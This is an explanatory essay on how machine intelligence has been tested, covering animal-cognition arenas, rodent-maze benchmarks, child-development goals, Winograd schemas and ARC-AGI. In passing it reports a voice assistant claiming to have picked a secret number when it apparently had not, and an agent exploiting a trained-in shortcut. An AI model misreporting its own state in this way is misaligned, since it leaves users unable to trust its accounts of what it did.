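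| Level | What the agent has to do | Agent outscores child |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach food in an open arena | 35% |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better of the rewards in view | 43% |
| 3. Static obstacles | Get around or over things to reach food | 3% |
| 4. Avoidance | Reach food without touching harmful areas | 17% |
| 5. Spatial reasoning and support | Infer where food is from where it isn't | 13% |
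| 6. Generalisation | Solve earlier kinds of task in new colours | 10% |
| 7. Internal modelling | Continue when the lights go out | 19% |
| 8. Object permanence and working memory | Find food that has moved out of sight | 5% |
| 9. Numerosity and advanced preferences | Judge which group of rewards is worth most | 14% |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Move one object to get at another | 25% |

The differences between agents and children were statistically significant on levels 3 to 10, but not on levels 1 and 2. Agents did relatively well on level 10, which tested tool use, only because the children found it hard too.

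A recolouring test suggests that some of the agents' successes had little to do with understanding. One level 6 task only requires going to the food, much like a task in level 1, but the walls, floor and ceiling are an odd colour. The agents' scores on the two tasks differed enormously, and they did badly on level 6 as a whole. The colours don't affect how to reach the food, and they did not trouble the children. Trrrrr relied on a different shortcut. Its developers had rewarded it in training for gaining height, so it headed for ramps.

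The children did worse than Beyret and colleagues expected. At least six children solved each of the 40 tasks, so all the tasks were possible, but the average child fell below the average pass mark. Voudouris and colleagues warn against assuming that a task is easy for humans because an animal can do it. Crows are known for bending wire into hooks, but children do not reliably think of doing this until they are between 8 and 10. The children tested had twice as long as the agents for each task, because adults in a pilot study could not solve several tasks within the original limits. The children's results fell into two loose groups, which were related to how often they played games with a joystick and not to their age. So the arena partly measures how comfortable a player is with the controls.

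The tests are no longer secret, and later agents have trained on them. In their 2023 paper, Voudouris and colleagues trained Dreamer-v3, a more advanced reinforcement-learning agent, on one version of every task before testing it on all 900. Even with this deliberate contamination, it would have come only 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition. A program with a few hand-written rules for steering towards food would have come 27th. A program could therefore score near the middle of the field without learning anything, and the results by level are much more informative than the total.

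### Language models take the controls

By 2024 language models could read images as well as text. *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three of them in the arena: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model attempted the children's 40 tasks three times, with written instructions about the objects and how to move but no training in the arena.

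The models passed some of the tasks in the first two levels but only the occasional task after that, and they scored close to zero on the hardest levels. The children did better throughout, and no model did better than the top ten agents from 2019. Showing the models a worked example with pictures made no consistent difference.

These models could explain object permanence in a paragraph, but the way they controlled the ball makes it hard to establish that they lacked the ability itself. A child presses a key and sees the result at once, whereas a model had to write a short script, such as "turn 180 degrees" or "go forward 10", and saw a single picture once the script had finished. A model that turned around might never see food lying to one side. Models often lined up almost perfectly with the food, narrowly missed it, and had to come back. They could write at most 30 scripts per task, a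 limit that Mecattaf and colleagues imposed to save money.

Coarse control is especially damaging on level 8. To infer that food is behind a wall, a player has to see it go there, and a model that receives one picture per script may miss that moment. A failure could then mean either that the model doesn't understand that hidden things still exist or that it never knew anything was hidden. Results on the easier levels also suggest trouble with the controls, since going around a wall is not a hard problem for a system that can describe the wall. The study shows what three models from mid-2024 could do with coarse controls, but it provides little evidence about the competence of those models or later ones.

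### Nine rodent experiments in text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026), released in April 2026, tests language models on nine standard rat and mouse experiments, converted into maps made of typed characters. The model can step forward, turn left, turn right or stay put. It plans up to eight moves at a time, has access to its last five exchanges, and can keep notes of up to 500 characters.

One of the nine is the Morris water maze, in which a mouse swims until it finds a platform hidden under the surface and learns the platform's location over repeated trials. Another is the radial arm maze, where four of eight corridors contain food and the animal should not enter the same one twice. In the shuttle box, a signal precedes an electric shock, which the rat can avoid by crossing to the other compartment in time.

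The model gets the same instructions for all nine tasks. It is told that it is in a behavioural experiment and should collect as much reward as possible, but not what earns the reward. The instructions also include some general advice that a rat doesn't get, such as repeating whatever brought a reward and keeping track of its position.

| System | Average success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
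| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% |
| Rats and mice (estimated) | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best model with downloadable weights | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% |
| Random moves | 38.0% |

Four models scored above the rodents. The biggest advance was in the radial arm maze, which requires the animal to remember where it has already been. Mice solve it an estimated 70% of the time. The best downloadable model solved it 10% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved it every time. ChatGPT Voice could not retain a five-digit number through a guessing game, probably because it had nowhere to store one. In CheeseBench, a model can write down which corridors it has visited. Using notes this way is a real ability, but it doesn't show that the model could remember the corridors without them.

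### How firm is the comparison with rats?

Bugaud estimated the 78.9% figure from published learning curves, not from rats or mice that did these tasks. The curves record measures such as swim length or number of errors, and he used them to estimate how often a trained animal would have met CheeseBench's standard for success. He calls the results order-of-magnitude reference points. The shuttle-box figure of 70%, for instance, comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, whereas sedentary rats reached about 53%. The comparison unfairly favours the animals in one respect, because their figures describe performance after 4 to 30 training sessions, while the models started fresh.

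The scoring also favours the models. Each model did every task in three formats: a map from above, a cropped map centred on itself, and a rough first-person view. Only its best format for each task counted. With ten trials per format, luck can raise the best score. A model with a true success rate of 50% in all three formats would get a best score of about 63% on average. Bugaud reports that counting only the map from above lowers the scores by about 5 to 15 points, which would put Claude Opus 4.7 somewhere between 72% and 82%, possibly below the rodents. Even with its best formats counted, it succeeded in 78 of 90 trials, compared with 71 for the rodent estimate.

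The water maze has a more basic flaw. In the original experiment, the mouse cannot see the platform and has to remember where it is, but the text map marks the platform with a symbol. A simple route-finding program that heads for any visible goal solves the task every time. Success shows that a model can read a map, but provides no evidence of the spatial memory that the experiment measures. The star maze, another of the nine, also marks a goal that would be hidden from the animal.

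The models may have an advantage over rodents because psychology papers and textbooks have described mazes and lever-pressing experiments for a century. A model that recognises the apparatus may already know what it is supposed to do, and the instructions make the apparatus easier to recognise by mentioning a behavioural experiment. An unfamiliar apparatus would distinguish a model that works out the task from one that recalls it, as the corks distinguished between two explanations of the crows' behaviour, but CheeseBench does not include one.

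Bugaud notes that the benchmark measures a model together with its interface. One small model scored between 20% and 57% depending only on the interface, and it did better when it could see one past exchange than when it could see ten. The trials were few and the figures are rough, but this spread is wider than the gap between any of the leading models and the rodents.

The shuttle box results fit worst with Moravec's ladder of animals, which places learning from punishment at the mouse and abstract reasoning at the human, two generations later. Most of the leading models avoided the shock only 10% to 40% of the time, well below the rats. A much simpler reinforcement-learning program avoided it every time but scored zero on all the spatial mazes. That program keeps a table of the rewards each action has brought and a record of where each move led, which it uses to plan routes back to goals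 it has already found. Bugaud suggests that the stronger models hesitate to act while the rewards are still unclear, though he has not tested this.

A higher score on CheeseBench would not meet Brooks's standard for a mouse either. He asked for a system with an ongoing existence, and a model in this test carries forward only its last few moves and 500 characters of notes.

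## Goals set by the abilities of young children

Turing ended his 1950 paper with a plan for building a machine that could play the imitation game. He estimated that about sixty programmers might write the program by hand in fifty years, if none of their work was thrown away. He preferred to write a much shorter program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. This process resembles evolution, but it should be faster if the experimenter can trace a weakness to its cause.

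Turing had tried teaching a simple machine with rewards and punishments, and he thought these could be only part of the teaching method. Each reward or punishment gives the pupil at most one bit of information, so picking out one word from a thousand takes about ten of them. A child who learned a whole poem this way, with a blow for every "no", would be hit many times. Turing therefore wanted a separate channel through which the teacher could give orders in some language. He concluded from the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that a pupil can learn without particular senses as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

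He also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine, though able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computation, where the aim is to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. This is an early statement of the problem of understanding a trained system. Even the machine's teachers would have to study or question it like anyone else.

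### Teaching the machine to talk first

*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) describes a more detailed plan of this kind. Its machine, the Learner, starts in a text-only world, like an old adventure game, with walls, water and objects such as a pear and a mug. It moves around by typing commands. A simple program called the Teacher sets it tasks and rewards it when its response exactly matches one of a few stored answers. The Learner can also ask the Teacher for information.

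Such a Teacher could not teach much English. Mikolov and colleagues wanted the Learner to learn how to learn, so that people could take over and teach it new skills from a few examples. They wanted it to pick up related skills easily, as someone who has mastered addition picks up subtraction.

In this plan, people can question the machine almost from the start, before it can see or has a body. But the plan meets only the first condition for a useful answer, which is language. Mikolov and colleagues made no claims about what would happen inside the machine and did not discuss whether its statements about itself would be true.

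Machines did learn language early, though not through lessons of this kind, and people then began instructing language models in plain words, as Mikolov and colleagues had hoped. Long-term memory has been harder. Mikolov and colleagues complained that the methods of 2015 could not store and combine learned skills. A language model still loses a lesson when the conversation ends, unless a person or the model saves it in a file.

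Machines designed to develop more like children, by exploring the world and interacting with people, had less success with language. Stefik and Price reported in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) that these projects had not fully reached the level of a two-year-old, whose speech is not yet fluent.

### Brooks's four goals

Brooks, who expected no mouse-level machine before 2030, also set goals based on children. In 2018, Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, proposed that researchers aim for:

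- **The object recognition of a two-year-old**, who knows that an oddly shaped chair is a chair, and can recognise giraffes after seeing one picture of a giraffe.
- **The language understanding of a four-year-old**, who can follow a long conversation, cope with unfamiliar accents and tell when someone is interrupting.
- **The manual dexterity of a six-year-old**, who can tie shoelaces, use chopsticks, fold clothes and safely pick up a cat.
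- **The social understanding of an eight-year-old**, who can describe their own beliefs and intentions, and knows that other people's may differ.

He refused to turn these goals into tests because he wanted competence and thought that any fixed test would reward performance. The imitation game had become a contest that "pretty dumb chat bots" could win, and he believed that competitions in general lead to groupthink and gaming the rules. He wanted well-informed people to judge a machine after spending a long time with it and with children of the right age. He offered no formal definition of success, and compared the goals to art, which most people recognise without one.

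Nobody can check whether a robot has met a goal of this kind. If two well-informed people disagree about a robot, neither can show that the other is wrong, and its designers cannot tell whether this year's version is closer to the goal than last year's. Spending a long time with a robot does not make someone a reliable judge. Brooks has in effect proposed a test with judges but no rules, so it is open to the same problem as the 2025 imitation game, where interrogators relied heavily on style.

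### Sloman's ladder

Sloman was planning a robot with many of the abilities of a child aged two to five. In *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project*, a set of notes he last revised in 2007, he argued that a target can be precise without being a number. He proposed writing hundreds or even thousands of scenarios, like short film scripts, and arranging them roughly in order of difficulty.

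In his example, a child wants a box from a high shelf. In the first scenario, a ladder is already in place, and the child climbs it to get the box. In the next, the box is too far to one side, so the child has to climb down and move the ladder. Later, another child's ladder is too short to reach the shelf at a safe angle, and the robot suggests moving its foot closer to the wall and offers to hold it. Later still, the robot builds a ladder, notices that the rungs are loose and refuses to climb.

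Designers could train a robot to do any one of these things, which worries Brooks. Sloman's answer is to set a great many such tasks and require the robot to do them without separate programming or training for each.

Many of the scenarios also have a "meta-scenario", in which someone asks the robot about what it is doing. If it is asked why it is climbing the ladder, a good answer is "To get the box". "To get to the top of the ladder" is accurate but misses the point of the question. Sloman thought no robot of the time could answer these questions.

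These tests are easier to pass now, so they show less. A language model can explain why people climb ladders, so it could give the right answer even if something else had caused the robot to climb. Claude, similarly, described carrying the one when it had added in a different way. Sloman suggests changing the circumstances, for instance by adding a nearer ladder that is freshly painted. A good explanation would mention the paint. But a model could also infer this from the scene, so an experimenter would have to change the robot's reason while keeping the scene the same. Sloman called observations of behaviour shallow because infinitely many mechanisms could explain them.

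### Where will she look?

Psychologists already had precise tests for some of what Brooks wanted. The **false-belief task** tests whether a child understands that someone else can believe something untrue. Brooks describes a version with a toy elephant, which goes as follows if we call the other person Anna:

1. The child watches Anna see that the elephant is in box A and that box B is empty.
2. Anna leaves the room.
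3. The experimenter moves the elephant to box B while the child watches.
4. The experimenter asks the child where the elephant is. The right answer is box B, which shows that the child has followed events.
5. The experimenter asks where Anna will look for the elephant when she returns.

Anna will look in box A. A child who assumes that everyone knows what they know will say box B. One correct answer could easily be a guess, but a child who guesses would get all five such stories right only about 3% of the time.

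A machine might pass this test without being able to predict what people will do from a false belief. It may instead be recalling the story, which psychologists have told in many variations, or applying the rule that people look where they last saw something. Testers can check for this by changing a detail that matters, as with the corks in the crow experiment. If the boxes are transparent, or Anna watches through a window as the elephant moves, she will look in box B, and a system that has only learned to name the first box will get it wrong. Passing both versions is better evidence that the system keeps track of what Anna knows, at least in a written story.

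### What surprises a baby

Babies cannot answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. In a 1985 experiment, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they grew bored and began to look away sooner. They then put a box behind the screen, in its path, and showed the babies two events. In one, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped on reaching it. In the other, an experimenter secretly removed the box once it was hidden, and the screen kept going until it lay flat, as if the box had vanished.

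The infants looked longer at the impossible event, the full swing, even though they had already grown bored of that movement, so a liking for new movements alone doesn't explain the result. They might prefer bigger movements, but experimenters can check this by repeating the swings with no box in the way. If the preference disappears, the best explanation is that the infants expected the hidden box to still be there and to stop the screen.

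*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) dates the expectation that hidden objects still exist to as early as three and a half months, much earlier than Piaget thought. But looking longer at an unexpected event requires very little of an infant, and it doesn't show that the infant could find the object or explain where it went.

Researchers can't time a machine's gaze, but if it predicts video, they could compare its errors on possible and impossible films. Larger errors on the impossible ones would suggest that it predicts hidden objects will persist. Zhang and colleagues chose a harder task, in which the machine has to finish the film itself.

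### Where the goals stand in late 2026

Of Brooks's goals, machines have made the most progress on a four-year-old's language and some of an eight-year-old's social understanding. They still have trouble with a two-year-old's understanding of objects and a six-year-old's manual dexterity, so their progress has not followed the order in which children develop these abilities.

**Language** is the furthest along, at least in writing. Brooks complained that the voice assistants of 2018 could not keep track of a conversation as a four-year-old can. Language models can, and they easily handle hypothetical questions and unfinished sentences. GPT-4.5 passed for a person in five-minute chats in 2025. However, much of what Brooks described cannot be tested in a typed conversation. A four-year-old in a group can work out from people's eyes and voices who is talking to whom, and notices when someone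 familiar sounds different from usual. The voice games with ChatGPT involved only one other player, so they did not test group conversation either.

**Social understanding** in language models is strong when the situation is a written story. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both gave correct answers about deception and irony in the study by Zhao and colleagues, though the study does not show how often they succeeded. A written story also makes the task easier by selecting the facts that matter. Stefik and Price describe a toddler who sees his father at a closet door, arms full of parcels, and runs over to open it. Nobody has told the toddler what his father wants, or that reaching for the handle would make the parcels fall.

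Brooks's eight-year-old can also describe their own beliefs and intentions, and the models do worse at this. ChatGPT Voice said it had picked a secret number when it apparently hadn't. A model may be able to explain what Anna believes about the elephant but still be wrong about its own state.

**Object recognition** is harder to judge, because Brooks's goal covers much more than naming what is in a picture. It includes colour constancy, the ability to see an object as the same colour in different light. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found vision-language models, which handle both images and text, unreliable at this. They considered such models too weak at basic physical reasoning to judge their experiment, so they used human judges.

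The experiment tested 14 video-generating models on 300 short animated scenes. Each model received a written description and the first half of a scene, usually two and a half seconds long, and had to produce the rest. In one scene, three balls roll into a tunnel and must come out in the same lanes. In another, a ball is under one of three cups on a turntable, and the video must show the correct cup being lifted after half a turn. Twenty people compared pairs of the resulting videos without knowing which models had made them.

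Some of the models' errors would surprise a baby. Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 produced a fourth ball at the end of the tunnel, and Seedance 2.5 lifted the wrong cup and put the ball under it. The most common error, made even by the two top-ranked models, Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, was to let a ball pass through a hole half its width. Infants notice such violations in their first six months.

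In one way the machines had a harder task than the infants, because they had to produce the correct outcome and the infants only had to look. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Hood, Carey and Prasada in which two-year-olds showed no knowledge of solidity when they had to predict what would happen. Some of the models also repaint the original film frame by frame, so they cannot show events that come after it ends. The experiment had no pass mark and tested no children. It ranked the models against one another, partly on how natural the motion looked, so one would have come first even if all had been bad.

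These results bear on an old disagreement about how much structure a child machine needs built in. Turing hoped it would need little, and Mikolov and colleagues also wanted to start from a blank slate. Brooks and Sloman think evolution has given children a good deal of built-in structure, and Brooks would build some of it into machines. The success of language models favours Turing's view. Video models still lose track of balls after training on a great deal of footage, which favours Brooks's view, but not decisively. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 1.5 million of their own animations, without changing its design, and it came third in the exam. The exam used the same 150 kinds of scene as the training, so the result may not carry over to other scenes.

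### Six-year-old hands

**Dexterity** has improved quickly in the past few months. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the product page for a robot-control model released in November 2026, advertises "human-level dexterity" with a many-jointed robot hand. The company tested the model on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and serving food with tongs. In Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot using the model picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them with 96% success. But Google did not disclose the number of trials, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), so this could mean 24 successes out of 25 or 960 out of 1,000. Sorting known parts on a production line also falls well short of Brooks's goal, which requires a robot to cope with new objects in a place it has never been.

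General-purpose language models can now also control robots. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. They practised each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code they wrote, a simple way to supply the long-term memory that Mikolov and colleagues wanted. They then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and objects.

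OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without knocking anything over, but none got any laundry into the washing machine.

The table lists the dishwasher task from that test alongside some results from real robots. The Gemini Robotics figures come from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The GPT-6 Astra figures date from September and come from 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

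| Task | System | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bowl | GPT-6 Astra | 19 of 20 |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 52% |
| Fit a round puzzle piece into its slot | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 20 |
| Put a dish in a dishwasher rack (simulated) | All models tested | 5 of 90 |

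Google's previous model never managed the toolbox or the dustpan, so the new one is an improvement, but 52% with a dustpan does not sound like human-level dexterity. However, none of these tests included six-year-olds, and children can do worse than adults expect, as they did in the Animal-AI arena.

The robotics company XDOF has models control a real two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to tie a knot in a rope or unfold a T-shirt, which Brooks's six-year-old can do but earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

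Robots are also slow. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks in another test on real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. Playground, whose business is evaluating robot-control systems, calculates that the completion rate would reach nine in ten within a year if progress continued at the pace of the last three months, but only about one in four at the pace of the last two years.

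## Puzzles designed so that memory does not help: Winograd schemas and ARC

Brooks expected people to find ways of passing any fixed test without the competence it was supposed to measure. Two well-known tests were meant to make that impossible. The Winograd Schema Challenge uses sentences that seem to require common sense to understand, and ARC uses puzzles whose rules the solver has never seen. Machines have now passed both, and people disagree about what this shows.

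### One word changes the answer

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" obviously refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed that pairs of sentences like this could replace the imitation game. He named them after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis had a similar pair about councillors who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared, or advocated, violence.

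Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, object that the imitation game rewards deception and that two judges can disagree about the same conversation. In their test, nobody has to pretend anything and no expert has to mark the answers. They set four rules for a pair:

1. The sentence mentions two parties of the same kind, such as two women or two objects.
2. It contains a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either.
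3. The question is which of them the pronoun refers to.
4. Replacing one special word changes the answer, and the sentence still makes sense.

The fourth rule is the main defence against tricks. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the nearest noun will be right about one sentence in the pair and wrong about the other, so it will average 50%, as will any other program that ignores the special word.

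Some tricks do use the special word. Levesque and colleagues rejected a pair of sentences about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills can't be pregnant and the answer is clear without the rest of the sentence. They also rejected a sentence about a racecar that passed a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together, and suggested using a delivery truck instead. They wanted the test to be "Google-proof", meaning that access to a large amount of text would not help much, but the answer still had to be immediately obvious to an untrained person.

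Few sentences meet all these requirements. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, managed about three pairs an hour, and the set researchers usually use has only 273 sentences.

### From guesswork to 90%

The only Winograd schema contest took place in 2016. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that six programs attempted 60 pronoun questions in the qualifying round, taken mostly from existing texts. The best program scored 58%, not much better than chance. Most entrants had given their programs the knowledge needed for the published examples, which did not help with new ones.

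Language models then improved quickly. The first system to beat chance on the original sentences scored 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Others reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, compared with around 95% for people. The November system had extra training on WinoGrande, a collection of about 40,000 similar sentences written by paid workers.

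In June 2019, a model scored 89.0% on a version of the test built from unpublished schemas, so having read the answers online can explain at most part of the models' success.

Another possibility is that the designers had missed some cues. In 2018, Trichelair and colleagues found that simple associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, which points to the roof because people don't repair trees. But removing these sentences hardly changed the score. In *Back to Square One* (2021), Elazar, Zhang and colleagues retrained a model of the kind that had reached 90%, and it scored 89.71% on the full set and 89.45% without the 37.

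Elazar and colleagues then looked for less obvious cues by deleting the two nouns from each sentence. The trophy example became "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and the model still had to choose between trophy and suitcase. A person could only guess, but the model was right 60.7% of the time. Either the remaining words contained cues that people had not noticed, or the model had memorized some of the sentences during training. The sentences it solved included the trophy example, which hundreds of articles quote.

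They also marked the sentences in pairs, giving credit only if the model got both twins right. Its score fell from 89.7% to 79.4%, while the score for guessing fell from 50% to 25%. The model got 28 of the 272 sentences wrong and failed 28 of the 136 pairs, so it never got both twins wrong. In each failed pair it chose the same noun twice, as if the special word made no difference. In the other 108 pairs, it changed its answer when the word changed, as a reader who understood the sentence would.

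Without the extra training, the models did much worse. On a modified version of the test, the best model got 57.6% of the original pairs right, but on WinoGrande pairs no model reached the 25% expected from guessing. Elazar and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent progress came from training on similar sentences, and that nobody could teach common sense this way because there is too much of it.

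Davis and Morgenstern, two of the test's designers, joined Kocijan and others in declaring it defeated in 2022. They concluded that the test had been easy for people and easy to mark, but had never been an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need to solve the sentences the way people do. They quote a 2011 email in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that engineers would find clever methods for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Their verdict applies to the models of that period, not to those of 2026.

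### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, took a different approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer can give a machine almost any amount of skill at a fixed task, either by building in knowledge or by providing enough practice. Its skill may therefore reveal more about the developer's effort than about the machine's intelligence. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and its experience. In simplified form, what each task contributes to the measure is

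generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

*Priors* are what the system knows at the start, *experience* is what it meets while learning, and *generalisation difficulty* is how far the task goes beyond that experience. The full definition averages over many tasks and gives more weight to valuable ones. If two people start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a card game, one after ten games and the other after a thousand, the first is more intelligent by this measure. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's rival definition rates an agent by how well it performs.

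*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, raises the mild objection that learning efficiently is clearly a sign of intelligence but may not be all there is to it. The definition is also difficult to apply in practice, because Chollet defines its quantities in terms of the lengths of the shortest computer programs for various jobs, and no general method can calculate those lengths.

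His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), avoids the calculation by trying to make priors and experience the same for everyone. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist or what it means for one thing to be inside another. Each puzzle has its own rule and comes with only a few examples. If every solver has the same knowledge and sees the same examples, differences in their scores should reflect how efficiently they learn.

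### A puzzle worked in words

An ARC puzzle consists of pairs of grids, each up to 30 cells by 30, in which every cell has one of ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. Here is a simple invented example:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | A red shape of five cells on the left, a blue shape of two on the right | The red shape alone |
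| Example 2 | A blue shape of four cells on the left, a red shape of three on the right | The blue shape alone |
| Example 3 | A green shape of two cells on the left, a red shape of six on the right | The red shape alone |
| Test | A yellow shape of three cells, a grey shape of seven and an orange shape of five | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be to keep the red shape, the one on the left or the larger one. The second example rules out "red" and the third rules out "left". Only "larger" fits all three, so the answer is the grey shape alone. None of the examples had three shapes, so the solver has to extend the rule slightly, but most people would do this without noticing.

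A solver can't look up the answer to an ARC puzzle, but one that has practised on thousands of puzzles about picking out a shape will probably find the rule faster than one that has never seen such a puzzle. Chollet's formula would count that practice as experience and give less credit for the result. A test score doesn't show how much the solver has practised, and most of the argument about ARC is about this problem.

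### Three versions in seven years

Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and annual contests. The foundation calls the tests ARC-AGI, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Machines progressed slowly at first, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). In a 2020 contest, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Two people who took the first version of the test scored 97% and 98%, according to the foundation's earlier reports.

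In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version of ARC, at a cost of about $20 per puzzle. It scored 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. o3 was an early reasoning model, meaning it worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had trained it on some of ARC's public practice puzzles, as the rules allowed.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but longer chains of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 people to make sure that all were solvable, though an average person would not necessarily solve them all. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results of 4 December 2026, four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize, and Yi-Chia Chen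 came first with 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

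The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number people take, so 60% does not mean that a system finished 60% of the games. Only actions in the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. People can solve every game, usually in a few minutes.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Early result | 20% (2020 contest) | 24% (2025 contest) | Below 1% (leading models, March 2026) |
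| Later result | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) | 91.25% (2026 contest) | 100% or 81.2%, depending on the setup (December 2026) |

### The same model with two scores

A language model needs software called a harness to play a game. The harness sends the model each picture of the grid, returns the model's move to the game and determines what the model can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. Another type, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long.

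| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The adapter also made the test cheaper. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, with the adapter, the model scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". For this model, remembering earlier reasoning mattered more than extra reasoning at each move.

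OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, though it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness, but Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

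A model that loses its reasoning after each move has much the same problem as ChatGPT Voice had with its secret number. People who play these games remember their thoughts between moves, so the adapter seems fairer for deciding whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. On that harness, scores rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, a very large improvement for two months. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

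A model's score is harder to interpret when the model runs inside a larger system. NVIDIA (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30% to 100% when it ran inside the company's agent system. The more such a system does, the more of the credit may belong to its designers.

### Did the machines improve, or was the test flawed?

The ARC contests use hidden puzzles to rule out stored answers. But hidden puzzles can be so similar to public ones that practice helps almost as much as having the answers. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with the first two versions of ARC. To provide this practice, a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat this millions of times.

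Its evidence is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of which number stood for which colour, but its reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC does. The model had clearly been exposed to ARC data, but this doesn't show how much the exposure helped. ARC's public puzzles have been online since 2019, so a model could have learned the colour code just from text about them.

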